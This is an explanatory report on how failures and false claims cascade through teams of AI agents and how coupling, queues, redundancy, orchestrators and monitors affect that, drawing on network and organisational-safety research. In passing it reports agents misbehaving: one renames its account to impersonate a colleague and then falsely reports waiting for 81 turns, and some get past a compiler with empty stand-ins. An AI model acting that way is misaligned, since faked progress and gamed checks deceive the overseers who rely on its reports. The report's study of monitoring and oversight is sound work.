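Xie and colleagues added a program that inspects every message between agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It lets through claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender, with the evidence and a request to rewrite. How it treats the remaining, uncertain claims depends on its mode. The fastest mode forwards them with a warning label, the balanced mode investigates those from influential agents, such as one that summarises the others' work, and the strict mode investigates them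 all.

The tests used one framework for each arrangement and compared this approach with three alternatives. In self-review, agents check their own messages before sending them. The AGrail guard accepts or rejects whole messages, and the control-flow guard checks which agent may act next.

| Method | Final result free of the false claim | Usable and free of the claim | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
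| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
| New program, fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| New program, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| New program, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The two guards kept the claim out mostly by stopping the team's work. The new program usually let the team finish, but even its fastest mode took about 150 seconds per usable result, compared with 92 seconds for self-review.

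The percentages are averages, and some cases were much worse. In LangGraph, the fastest mode kept out only 58% of claims that looked like company policy, and no mode kept out more than 77% of those that looked like security warnings. The program also needs a reference to check claims against, in this case a knowledge base that the researchers built. It may be less effective for claims that have no such reference.

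The researchers then removed parts of the program to see which mattered. When the program could not block messages, only 3.1% of results were free of the claim, compared with 2.2% with no protection. Detecting an error therefore did almost nothing unless the program could also stop it from reaching the next agent. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that agents often flagged a problem without removing it.

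### Work that failed workers leave behind

Overload can spread a failure between workers that never read one another's output, because the others must take on a failed worker's jobs. Suppose 100 workers can each handle ten jobs an hour, and 900 jobs arrive every hour. When all the workers are running, each handles nine. The group can lose ten workers, since the other 90 can just manage the load. If an eleventh fails, each remaining worker receives about 10.1 jobs an hour and its queue keeps growing. If long queues make workers crash, each crash adds to the load on the rest, and they fail faster and faster.

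How the controller redistributes work affects when the cascade begins. If it split a failed worker's nine jobs an hour between just two others, each would have 13.5, and a single failure would start the cascade. The cascade stops if the remaining workers have enough spare capacity, or if the controller refuses or postpones some of the work.

Retries can overload the group even if no worker crashes. If a share *f* of attempts time out and the controller requeues those jobs, each job needs an average of 1/(1 − *f*) attempts, the same formula as for branching. The group in the example runs at 90% of its capacity, so it falls behind once more than 10% of attempts time out. Overloaded workers are slower, which causes more timeouts and retries, so the overload can continue after its original cause has gone.

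### Loss of a service that others need

A worker can also fail because a service it needs is unavailable, even when its information is correct and its workload is normal. While the shop's database is down, every worker that has to read a price is stuck, and so is any worker waiting for one of them. The failure stops spreading at workers that can keep working without the service until it returns.

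A failure in one system can spread widely, as it did in an outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025. InfoQ (2025) reported that a hidden fault in an automated system that manages network addresses made DynamoDB, a database service, unreachable. Customers then also had trouble starting new virtual servers and running programs on two other Amazon services, because these all relied on the database.

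Problems with the virtual servers continued for 12 hours after the database was restored, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*. Resiliency Architect, an unsigned website and so a weaker source, attributes much of this to retries. The program that manages the physical servers had to re-establish control of them, and it queued this work faster than it could complete it. Jobs timed out and went back in the queue until engineers limited the incoming work. A backlog of network changes then delayed another program by two to three hours.

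A service failure can also lead to a wrong output. Wang and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator in 26 of 58 failed runs of a system called Magentic-One. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced, with no sign that the service had failed. The count comes from a text search of the logs, so it doesn't depend on the language model's annotations.

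### Two networks that depend on each other

A failure can do more damage when two systems depend on each other. Suppose the company's workers run on some of the same servers that they repair. When a server breaks, the worker running on it stops. Any broken servers assigned to that worker then stay broken, which may stop other workers.

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, studied mutual dependence mathematically. Their example is a power grid and a communication network, where the power stations need computers to control them and the computers need electricity. In the model, each node in network A has one partner in network B, and neither works without the other. A node must also have a connection, directly or through other nodes, to the largest working group in its own network. A cascade proceeds as follows:

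1. Some randomly chosen nodes in A fail, and their partners in B stop.
2. The gaps split A into separate groups. Only the largest keeps working, so the nodes outside it stop, along with their partners in B.
3. B now has gaps too. Its links run differently from A's, so it splits in different places, and more nodes stop in both networks.
4. The new gaps split A again, and the process continues until neither network splits any further.

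Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated this with a map of the power stations and internet servers involved in the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003. Another account, also titled *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), describes the sequence. One power station fails and four servers lose power, which cuts off three more servers. Power stations that depend on those servers then shut down, and the blackout eventually covers more than half of the system. The map uses real locations, but it does not reconstruct the actual event, because the researchers assumed that each server depended on the nearest power station.

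#### Why the collapse is abrupt

Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, *k* the average number of links per node within a network, and *m* the share still working at the end. In a large random network, a node has no link to the working group with probability e^(−*km*). In a single network, a node works if it survived and has at least one such link, so

*m* = *p*(1 − e^(−*km*)).

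With two interdependent networks, the node and its partner must each have a link to the working group in their own network. Buldyrev and colleagues' equations then reduce to

*m* = *p*(1 − e^(−*km*))².

When *m* is small, 1 − e^(−*km*) is roughly *km*. The right-hand side for a single network is then about *pkm*, so even a tiny working group can persist as long as *pk* is above 1. This is the same branching threshold as before, with *pk* in place of *R*, except that here the links keep the system working. With four links per node, a single network's working group shrinks gradually as nodes are lost and reaches zero when 25% of them remain.

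For two networks, the right-hand side is about *pk*²*m*², which is much less than *m* when *m* is small. A small working group therefore cannot sustain itself, and the system has either a large one or none. The threshold is *p* = 2.4554/*k*, or 61.4% with four links per node. (The abstract of the 2009 preprint by Buldyrev and colleagues gives the constant as 2.445, but the body of the preprint matches the published figure.) At the threshold, 31% of all nodes still work, and just below it none do.

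If 38% of the nodes fail at the start, the equation gives a final working share of 37%. If 40% fail, the final share is zero, whereas a single network with the same initial loss would keep 53% of its nodes working.

The collapse can also slow down and then speed up again. With an initial loss of 40%, the working share falls to 53%, 43%, 39% and 36% in the first four stages. The losses then shrink to about 1.5 percentage points per stage, and an operator who looked at the system around the eighth stage might conclude that it was stabilising. But the losses grow again, and nothing works after the fifteenth stage.

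#### What the model assumes

The figures of 25% and 61.4% apply to very large networks with random links, random initial failures and exactly one partner for every node. They also depend on nobody repairing anything during the cascade and on each node stopping as soon as it loses its connection to the largest group. The threshold is less sharp in small networks, and the published simulations used at least 1,000 nodes.

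A single network with a few very well-connected nodes tolerates random failures better than one with evenly spread links. The opposite is true when two networks depend on each other, because a well-connected node in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other that is easily cut off.

Teams of language-model workers break several of these assumptions. Worker 17 can repair a server without being connected to most of the other workers, so 61% of workers remaining should not be a special threshold. But the finding that mutual dependence can turn a gradual decline into a sudden collapse is still relevant. If a company's workers and the servers they repair depend on each other, a company that survived losing 38 workers shouldn't assume it would survive losing 40.

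### Partial failure in a robot swarm

Bjerknes and Winfield's *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* examines robots that fail only in part, whereas most of the cascades described so far begin with something that stops or is plainly wrong. Ten small robots moved together towards an infrared beacon, although no single robot could locate it. Robots that detected the beacon kept slightly further from their neighbours than those in the shade, which moved the whole group towards it. This required at least five robots.

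The researchers made robots fail in two ways. Some lost all power, while others lost only their motors and kept sending the infrared signals that the robots use to stay together. The table gives the average time the swarm took to leave the failed robots behind, based on ten trials of each kind of failure.

| Failure | Average time |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass a robot that has no effect on the swarm) | 328 s |
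| One robot without power | 387 s |
| Two robots without power | 453 s |
| One robot without motors | 879 s |
| Two robots without motors | 1,279 s, and the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 trials |

The robots drove around one that had lost power, as they would any obstacle. But a robot without working motors still signalled that it was part of the swarm, so the others stayed near it, and healthy robots sometimes remained behind with it permanently.

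#### Why a larger swarm was less reliable

Bjerknes and Winfield then calculated how long larger swarms would take to get away from a failed robot. On average, a swarm has to move half its diameter. Its diameter grows with the square root of the number of robots, and its speed falls by the same factor, so the time grows in proportion to the number of robots. They estimated it at about 88 seconds per robot, based on the trial with one motor failure.

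Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that a robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, a figure from an earlier study of 13 robots. At that rate, about 3% of the robots in a swarm of ten fail in the time the swarm needs to leave one failed robot behind. In a swarm of 35, the share reaches 10%, the most they assumed the swarm could tolerate. They used the formula for a pool of spares, requiring 90% of the robots to keep working. It gave a reliability of about 0.9 for 20 robots but only 0.5 for 40. If robots lasted 24 hours on average, a swarm of 70 would have a reliability of 0.9.

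These figures come from a model because the researchers never tested more than ten robots. The model treats every failure as the worst kind, and its 10% limit comes from trials in which one or two robots out of ten failed. The decline also depends on the robots having to interact to achieve the result. When each robot can do the job alone, as when 60 workers repair 60 unrelated faults, a stuck robot has much less opportunity to hold back the others. Still, the study refutes the common assumption that a swarm automatically becomes more reliable as it grows.

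#### Why partial failure can be worse

An agent that fails only partially continues to influence the others, unlike one that fails completely. The controller will replace an agent that crashes, but not one that gets stuck and keeps reporting progress. The stuck agent may hold a database lock and make other agents wait, or send them wrong results that they accept.

An agent that has failed can still look normal. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code, copy the code and start a server. Instead, it changed the name on its own chat account to "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. A check that the agent was running and responding would not have detected the problem, and restarting the agent from an earlier state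 would not have restored the account name.

*Anticipating Degradation* (2025) points out that many robot faults develop gradually, and proposes dealing with them before they interfere with the swarm. In almost all the cases it tested, this worked at least as well as reacting after a fault had appeared. If a worker's repairs take longer each night, a controller could likewise replace the worker while it still does its job.

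## How tightly agents should depend on one another

Designers accept links that can spread failures because those links are also useful. Worker 17 can reopen the shop as soon as worker 41 reports that the database is ready. A shared job list stops two workers from repairing the same server, and a shared queue lets idle workers take jobs from busy ones. Tight coupling therefore makes a system faster and more consistent, and lets workers help one another. Loose coupling leaves time to notice a mistake, limits how far it spreads, and makes a worker easier to replace because fewer others rely on it.

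Neither a tight nor a loose link between agents is always better. Suppose 2% of worker 41's reports are wrong, and each wrong one takes ten hours to clean up. If worker 17 acts on every report immediately, the average time lost is 12 minutes per repair. If it waits for an hourly check that catches every mistake, the shop stays closed for an extra 30 minutes on average, so the tight link is better. A program that takes one minute to check the date on the database copy is better still. If it catches nine in ten wrong reports, the average time lost falls to about 2.2 minutes, including the check.

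### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known case against tight coupling in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of a paper on the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both tightly coupled and interactively complex. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and start a cascade. Such accidents can be rare, but Perrow called them normal because they follow from the way the system is built.

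*Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's book for a university course, traces the Three Mile Island accident to four failures within thirteen seconds. Two cooling pumps stopped. Emergency pumps started, but valves left closed since maintenance two days earlier blocked their water, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown this. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck. A light on the control panel misled the operators, because it showed only that the order to close the relief valve had been sent. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and the reactor lost a third of its coolant. Meanwhile, the operators followed standard procedure and reduced the emergency water supply, which made matters worse. Like that light, an agent's report that it has issued a command doesn't show that the command was carried out.

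Perrow also saw a conflict between local and central control. When failures interact in unforeseen ways, the people closest to them must be free to act at once. But in a tightly coupled system, one operator's action changes the problem that others face, so somebody has to coordinate from the centre. An organisation that is good at one tends to be bad at the other. In the running example, worker 41 may be the only agent that has read an odd entry in the database log, while only the controller knows that eight other repairs need that database. Software eases the conflict because the controller can request the whole log in seconds. But doing this for all 60 repairs would fill its context, so it still has to rely on the workers' summaries for most of them.

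Perrow proposed dividing a system into modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the next. Engineers can also test modules separately. He favored abandoning dangerous systems that cannot be divided, including existing nuclear power plants.

Perrow's definition of a normal accident makes his theory hard to test. He says that Chernobyl and Fukushima were not normal accidents, because the managers had not tried hard to be safe. Investigators can usually find some management failure after a disaster, so there are few clear cases for judging the theory.

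### The high-reliability reply

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work under time pressure and still have good safety records. Examples include US air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) found that a carrier has a steep formal hierarchy but adapts flexibly in its daily work. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features that this school recommends, including leaders who put safety first, constant training, learning from near misses, redundancy, and authority for the people closest to a problem.

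Aircraft carriers are one answer to Perrow's conflict, because they have a clear chain of command but allow even the lowest-ranking sailor to abort a landing. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) notes that sailors can only call off a landing, not order one. The decision is also simple, and peacetime crews can usually delay or divert an aircraft.

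A controller could give its workers the same one-way authority, so that any worker could block a risky action but only the controller could approve one. The drawback is false alarms. If each of 60 workers independently and wrongly objects to 1% of actions, 45% of actions will be blocked. If only the three workers whose repairs the action affects may object, this falls to 3%.

#### What the comparison settled

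The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against near misses with nuclear weapons. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that his cases can support either side. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, but that could be because of luck or good defences.

Leveson and colleagues think both sides misjudged which systems are tightly coupled. Perrow rated whole industries. He put aircraft in his most dangerous category, although airliners have very few accidents. He put manufacturing in a safer category, even though it includes oil refineries and chemical plants, which have many. He conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred an industry's coupling partly from how often it had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

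The high-reliability researchers made a similar mistake about air traffic control, which is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the airspace into sectors with controlled handovers, and aircraft stay far enough apart for someone to correct a controller's error in time. Its safety record therefore supports Perrow's view of coupling, but not his view that whole industries are bound to have accidents. The carriers are weaker evidence for the high-reliability school than they seem, because their landing accident rate is high compared with the rates of many other hazardous activities. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later account of the research, acknowledges that the units studied were parts of larger organisations and not necessarily representative of them.

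If coupling depends on the design and not on the industry, a company can choose how tightly to couple its agents. Leveson and colleagues add that engineers do not use loose coupling everywhere because it is often less efficient. For example, keeping aircraft farther apart reduces the number that can land in an hour.

### When added redundancy makes a system less safe

Redundancy is meant to contain failures, but the parts it adds can fail in new ways. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

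*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) describes three ways in which adding guards might not make nuclear sites more secure. All the guards may fail for the same reason (common-mode error), each may leave the work to the others (social shirking), or the extra protection may encourage people to take more risks (overcompensation).

Copies of one language model are prone to common-mode error because they tend to make the same mistakes. Redundancy adds complexity too. For example, a controller may mistake a slow worker for a crashed one and start a second repair. Dulac and colleagues warn that software for managing redundancy is often so complex that it introduces errors of its own. Redundancy also does not protect against a wrong specification, because every copy of the program follows it. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software, as designed, took a false signal from the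 landing legs as proof of touchdown and shut down the engines.

It is less clear whether social shirking applies. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed it, but it crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem. If a lone reviewer misses 20% of faults, three equally careful reviewers together miss 0.8%. But if each relies on the others and catches only 40%, the three together miss 21.6%, which is worse than one careful reviewer.

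An AI reviewer's output might change if its instructions mention other reviewers, even though it does not get bored. A company can test this by giving the reviewer the same faulty work with and without that information. It can also leave the information out, much as Sumner limited what the reviewers of the Bun translation saw. There is better evidence that agents can notice a problem without any of them taking responsibility for it. In Wang and colleagues' failed runs, agents often flagged errors that none of them removed. To prevent this, the controller can assign every warning to a named worker and keep the fault open until a test passes.

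Overcompensation mostly depends on the people in charge. Dulac and colleagues attribute the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather partly to confidence in a backup O-ring, which failed along with the first. A company whose new checker catches nine in ten wrong deletions may feel safe enough to allow 20 times as many deletions, which would double the damage. A controller that chooses actions by their expected results may also take more risks if it learns that a backup exists.

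A fourth problem, Norman adds, is that dedicated workers get around safeguards that slow them down, for instance by propping open a locked door. Some agents in the Bun translation similarly got past the compiler with empty stand-ins.

The evidence for Sagan's argument is mostly examples, which show that redundancy can backfire but not how often. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a generic security system in *How a System Backfires*, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. Bunn replies in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that more guards could still bring a substantial benefit, and that Sagan's argument shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought.

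### Why a few links can be safer than none

Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, found that groups of agents can be safer with some links between them than with none, although Perrow's argument might suggest the opposite. They used the sandpile model, in which grains of load fall on randomly chosen nodes. A node with *k* links topples when it holds *k* grains, passing one to each neighbour and leaving itself empty. The neighbours may then topple in turn.

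A node that topples sends out *k* grains, and each grain has a 1/*k* chance of landing on a node that is one grain short of toppling. Each toppling therefore causes one more on average, which is the threshold *R* = 1 of the branching model. Most cascades stay small, but a few become very large.

Brummitt and colleagues simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes each. Every node had three links within its own network, and some also had a link to the other network. As the share of nodes with a link to the other network rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%, or roughly 150 links, the chance of a cascade that toppled more than half of one network fell by about 70%. Beyond that point, adding links between the networks raised the chance again.

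The first links help because they divert load to the other network, which usually absorbs it. Additional links let diverted load return and let cascades spread from the other network. They also raise the total load, because in this model a node's capacity equals its number of links, and a system with more capacity comes to hold more load.

The best number of links depends on what the owner wants to prevent:

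- Small cascades became more common with every added link, so a network that wanted to avoid them would stay isolated.
- The largest cascades across both networks combined grew, mainly because of the extra load. When the researchers moved existing links instead of adding new ones, these cascades did not grow significantly.
- If one network had more capacity, the two preferred different numbers of links. In one simulation, the weaker network did best with links on about 5% of its nodes and the stronger one with links on about 30%.

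The researchers also simulated cascades on a map of two real power grids in the southeastern United States, which are joined by eight lines. They found that adding eight more lines made large cascades in one grid rarer, but the simulated load followed the sandpile rules, not the physics of electricity.

The 7.5% figure is not a recommendation for teams of agents, because the model assumes sparse random networks in which a toppled node returns to service immediately, while a crashed worker does not. Linking a node to another network also raises its capacity, but linking a worker to another group does not. The kind of link is a more useful guide than the figure. Links in this model carry excess load, whereas in the model by Buldyrev and colleagues, in which two interdependent networks collapsed together, a link meant that neither node could work without the other. Groups of workers should therefore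 be able to pass jobs to one another, but each should be able to keep running if the others stop.

### The controller as a point of failure

A controller that receives every report can stop a worker's error before others use it, but its own errors can reach every worker. Suppose 60 workers each send one report a night, 5% of the reports are wrong, and each wrong one spoils two other repairs. Without a check, six repairs go wrong each night. A controller that catches 90% of the wrong reports reduces this to 0.6. If the controller also sends all 60 workers a wrong instruction on one night in a hundred, that adds an average of 0.6 failed repairs a night. The controller prevents more failures than it causes as long as it sends wrong instructions on fewer than nine nights in a hundred. However, each wrong instruction spoils 60 repairs at once, which may be much harder to recover from than 60 failures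 spread over months.

*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on how often the controller is at fault. They built four systems in which OpenAI's GPT-4o directed several workers, and labelled each failure by hand as an error in planning and assignment or in tool use. The controller caused an average of 67.7% of the failures. Its share was highest, at 79%, in a system that searched news and a database of linked facts, where it often failed to reconcile conflicting reports. In the web-browsing system it was about 64%.

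These figures partly reflect the orchestrator's role. Zhu and colleagues found that the orchestrator could correct a moderate number of worker errors, but each correction added to its work, so some failures that began with a worker later looked like the orchestrator's. They also observed orchestrators that lost track of the task and then repeated steps or stopped too early. The models are old, and the shares don't show how often a system without an orchestrator would have failed.

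In a larger test with seven workers and 679 tasks, orchestrators that were good at catching workers' errors still often failed to complete the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 97 out of 100 for detecting and recovering from errors but completed only 29% of the tasks. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 44%.

Zhu and colleagues explain the failures by the growing text that an orchestrator has to read. They measure how undecided it is about which worker to call next with the entropy

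*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability that it chooses worker *i*. The value is 0 if the choice is certain and 2.8 if all seven workers are equally likely. In their equation, entropy swings up and down as the orchestrator tries out options, while the accumulating context slowly pushes it up. When the researchers replaced the workers' outputs with correct evidence, the fitted size of the swings fell from 3.16 to 0.49, and when they inserted noise, it rose to 9.85. This supports the view that bad reports burden the orchestrator. It is weaker support for the equation, which has six adjustable numbers and which the researchers fitted mainly over six steps.

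More reasoning didn't always help either. On its low reasoning setting, GPT-5 used about 69% fewer tokens than on the high setting, and its share of correct steps rose from 25% to 30%. Zhu and colleagues think a model's own long reasoning crowds out the workers' reports. Newer models may handle this better.

A company can reduce the damage from a faulty controller by sending each new instruction to a few workers first. If five workers try it and their results reveal a wrong instruction nine times in ten, the average number of repairs spoiled per wrong instruction falls from 60 to 10.5. The other 55 workers have to wait for one repair, or about ten minutes, before they can start. The company can also reduce the controller's workload by having ordinary programs check dates, disk space and test results, so that the controller reads only the reports that need judgement.

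### Ways to loosen coupling, and what they cost

The other methods also give up some speed, capacity or convenience to gain time or contain damage.

#### Queues

A queue lets a sender continue without waiting for the receiver. The earlier group of 100 workers can handle 1,000 jobs an hour and receives 900. If 20 workers stop for half an hour, the queue grows by 50 jobs, and once they return, the full group clears those jobs in another half hour.

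Queuing jobs delays them, and delayed instructions can become wrong. A job to restart server 212 may reach the front of the queue after another worker has fixed the server and customers are using it again. Each job therefore needs an expiry time, and the worker should check that the fault still exists before restarting the server. The queue also needs a maximum length, because otherwise an overload goes unnoticed until customers complain. Once the queue is full, the controller has to refuse or postpone routine updates.

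#### Spare capacity

If a group uses a share *u* of its capacity and stops completely for *T* hours, it needs

*T* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

hours to clear the backlog. At 90% use, a half-hour stop takes four and a half hours to clear. At 60%, it takes 45 minutes. The company would need 150 workers instead of 100 to handle the same 900 jobs at 60% use. Idle workers need not use many tokens, but the machines, software licences and model access reserved for them still cost money. The company must also resist giving the spare workers regular jobs, or they will be busy when it needs them.

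#### Separate groups

Splitting the workers into groups limits how many can fail in one cascade, if each group has its own queue, passwords and servers. But the groups can no longer share spare workers. The table compares three ways to arrange 80 workers for 60 faults, assuming each worker independently completes a repair 90% of the time and the controller notices every failure.

| Arrangement | Chance that all 60 repairs succeed | Workers that a cascade in one group can reach |
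|---|---|---|
| One pool of 80 workers | over 99.99% | 80 |
| Five separate groups of 16, each with 12 faults | 92% | 16 |
| The same groups, each able to borrow up to two workers | 99.7% | 18, if borrowed workers do not carry the failure home |

Limited borrowing recovers most of the benefit of a common pool because a group is rarely short of more than two workers. This resembles the result of Brummitt and colleagues, although the reason here is simpler. Before a borrowed worker returns to its own group, the controller should restart it with a clean context and new passwords so that it does not bring back a false claim or a corrupted file.

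Separate groups are also more work to maintain because the company has to update five sets of instructions. If it gives every group the same faulty manual, the separation does not help.

#### Limits on retries

Retries help with brief faults but make a lasting overload worse. Suppose the database is down and all 900 jobs an hour fail. Even with a limit of three attempts per job, the workers face 2,700 attempts an hour, when they can handle only 1,000. Retries at several levels also multiply. If the controller, the worker and the worker's database tool each make up to three attempts, a single job can produce 27 calls to the database.

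A limit for the whole group is safer. If retries may not exceed 5% of new jobs, the total stays at 945 attempts an hour. Longer, randomly varied waits between retries also keep the workers from all retrying at once. The drawback is that the company has to set aside some jobs that would have succeeded on another attempt. It also has to decide which actions are safe to repeat, such as deleting a temporary file, and which are not, such as refunding a customer.

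#### Automatic cut-offs

In software, a circuit breaker stops calls to a service after repeated failures. For example, after five failed database calls in a row, the workers might stop calling the database for two minutes, then have one worker try again. Meanwhile, the others can repair faults that do not involve the database.

A sensitive cut-off interrupts healthy services. If 10% of calls fail for ordinary reasons and the workers make 900 calls an hour, five failures in a row occur by chance about once in five days, and three in a row about 19 times a day. A less sensitive cut-off takes longer to react when the database is down.

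Counting failed calls also misses the more dangerous case in which the database promptly returns last year's prices. To catch that, the company needs a cut-off based on results, such as one that stops price updates if more than 5% of prices change within an hour. It would occasionally block a genuine sale until a person approved it.

#### Checkpoints

A checkpoint can be a saved state to which a worker can return, or an inspection that work must pass before it continues. Saving too often wastes time, while saving too rarely loses a lot of work in a crash. If saving takes *s* minutes and a worker crashes every *M* minutes on average, saving every *T* minutes costs a share *s*/*T* of its time, and crashes cost about *T*/(2*M*). The total is lowest at

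*T* = √(2*sM*).

A worker that takes two minutes to save its progress and crashes every 400 minutes should save every 40 minutes. It then loses about 10% of its time, half to saving and half to redoing lost work. Saving isn't worthwhile during a ten-minute repair, because the controller can start the repair again.

Restoring a worker to a saved state does not undo what it has already done elsewhere. If worker 17 refunds a customer, crashes and returns to a state saved before the refund, it may pay the customer again unless it checks the payment records. Restoring also brings back any mistake the worker had made before the state was saved. It would have fixed only a minority of the failures that Wang and colleagues examined.

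Inspections can stop such mistakes earlier, and they are most valuable just before an action that is hard to reverse. The company might let workers clear temporary files without an inspection, but require a program to compare the date and size of a database copy with the latest backup before worker 41 restores it. If the inspection takes a minute and worker 41 restores one database a night, the delay is trivial. Requiring the same inspection before every worker's every command would add half an hour to a 30-step repair.

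## Why many agents are harder to monitor

Inspections and cut-offs only help if a person or a program notices that something is wrong, which is harder with 100 agents than with one. The agents produce more than anyone can read, and they can cause harm through a combination of acts that each look harmless. Nobody can see the whole system at once. When many agents have worked on a result, it may also be unclear which agent's mistake spoiled it.

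### More activity than people can read

Researchers who study teams of people and robots call the number of robots that one person can look after the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. The neglect time, *N*, is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. The interaction time, *I*, is how long a person needs to check on it and instruct it. The fan-out is

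(*N* + *I*) / *I*.

Suppose a worker can run for nine minutes before an engineer should check it, and each check takes one minute. One engineer can then check ten workers in turn before the first needs checking again, so 60 workers need six engineers. For one engineer to manage all 60, each worker would have to run safely for 59 minutes between checks, or each check would have to take about nine seconds.

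Measurements with robots give similar numbers. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents an interface for supervising drones, reports that each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. About half of these interactions were take-offs, which took five seconds, and the others took 38 to 51 seconds. These times imply that one operator could supervise roughly 9 to 12 drones.

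Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found that the two most common versions of the fan-out formula overestimate how many robots a person can manage. The paper distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long the person thinks it can. Suppose each of the engineer's workers can work alone for nine minutes. If the engineer distrusts them and checks each one after four minutes, the fan-out falls from ten to five. If the engineer trusts them to work alone for 20 minutes, the fan-out appears to rise to 21, but each worker is overdue for attention for 11 of every 21 minutes.

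Olsen and Goodrich add that each robot takes more effort to manage as the number grows, because the person has to remember what all of them are doing. A robot can also seem to be making good progress while heading into a dead end, just as a worker can report steady progress on the wrong repair. Language-model workers are probably harder to check than drones in one respect, because an engineer can see a drone's position on a map but has to read a log to judge a repair.

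Companies already rely heavily on human review. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. They also cite a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other needed 29.6%. At 900 jobs an hour, the first would need about 353 reviews an hour and the second about 266. A company therefore can't work out how many reviewers it needs from accuracy alone.

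Reviewers also get worse under such a load, a decline Reid and colleagues call "oversight saturation". They come to trust the agents' output too much, approve requests by reflex, and may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the details a reviewer needs are scattered across components that can change or disappear. Reid and colleagues say review can fail in this way long before a serious error gets past it, so a clean record doesn't prove that reviewers are paying attention. The company could test them by planting known faults and counting how many they catch.

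*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that with hundreds of agents, the supervisor's main task becomes choosing which ones to examine. A random sample can catch common errors but will probably miss rare ones. If engineers read 5% of all actions, they have a 64% chance of seeing at least one of 20 similar mistakes, but only a 5% chance of seeing a single harmful deletion. The company should therefore inspect every action that is hard to reverse and sample the rest. The evaluation in *ParallelPilot* (2026) suggests that an interface designed for supervision also helps developers manage several coding agents at once.

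### Acts that are harmless one at a time

Even an engineer who read every log could miss some kinds of harm. Suppose the company keeps two backups of its customer database, on machines A and B, and lets a worker delete one as long as the other exists. Worker 12 needs space on A and confirms that B has a backup. At the same time, worker 30 needs space on B and confirms that A has one. Both workers then delete the backups, and none is left. Each log shows that the worker followed the rule, so the engineer would have to compare the two logs to discover the loss.

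*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a related problem, in which an attacker's instruction or an error spreads through a team while each agent still looks normal. After every turn, the monitor estimates how much one agent's activity helps to predict another's behavior, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It estimates this separately for messages, shared memory, tool results and execution, then combines the estimates into a table of which agents influence which others.

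The program then calculates the table's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of its two strongest patterns. It issues a first warning when λ₁, the sum λ₁ + λ₂ and the ratio λ₂/λ₁ all rise. For example, if λ₁ goes from 1.0 to 1.2 and λ₂ from 0.3 to 0.6, the sum rises from 1.3 to 1.8 and the ratio from 0.3 to 0.5, so the program issues a warning. It also looks for an unbroken chain of strong links before it declares that a cascade has begun.

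Venkatesh and colleagues report that this method detected attacks earlier and more accurately than programs that inspect message content, with less than 1% added delay. One test in the design adds no information. It checks whether the relative change in the ratio is larger than its absolute change, which is true of any increase from a starting value below one.

Such a monitor would also miss the two deletions, because neither worker influenced the other. To prevent that loss, the company needs a rule about the combined result. For example, a single program could count the backups and reserve one before it permits a deletion.

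### No single moment at which to look

#### Which event came first

To reconstruct a failure, an engineer needs to know the order of events, but the workers run on machines whose clocks differ slightly. Suppose worker 41 reports that the database is ready at 2:00:05 by its own clock. Worker 17 receives the report one second later, but its clock is four seconds behind worker 41's and shows 2:00:02. If the engineer sorts the logs by time, worker 17 appears to receive the report three seconds before worker 41 sends it.

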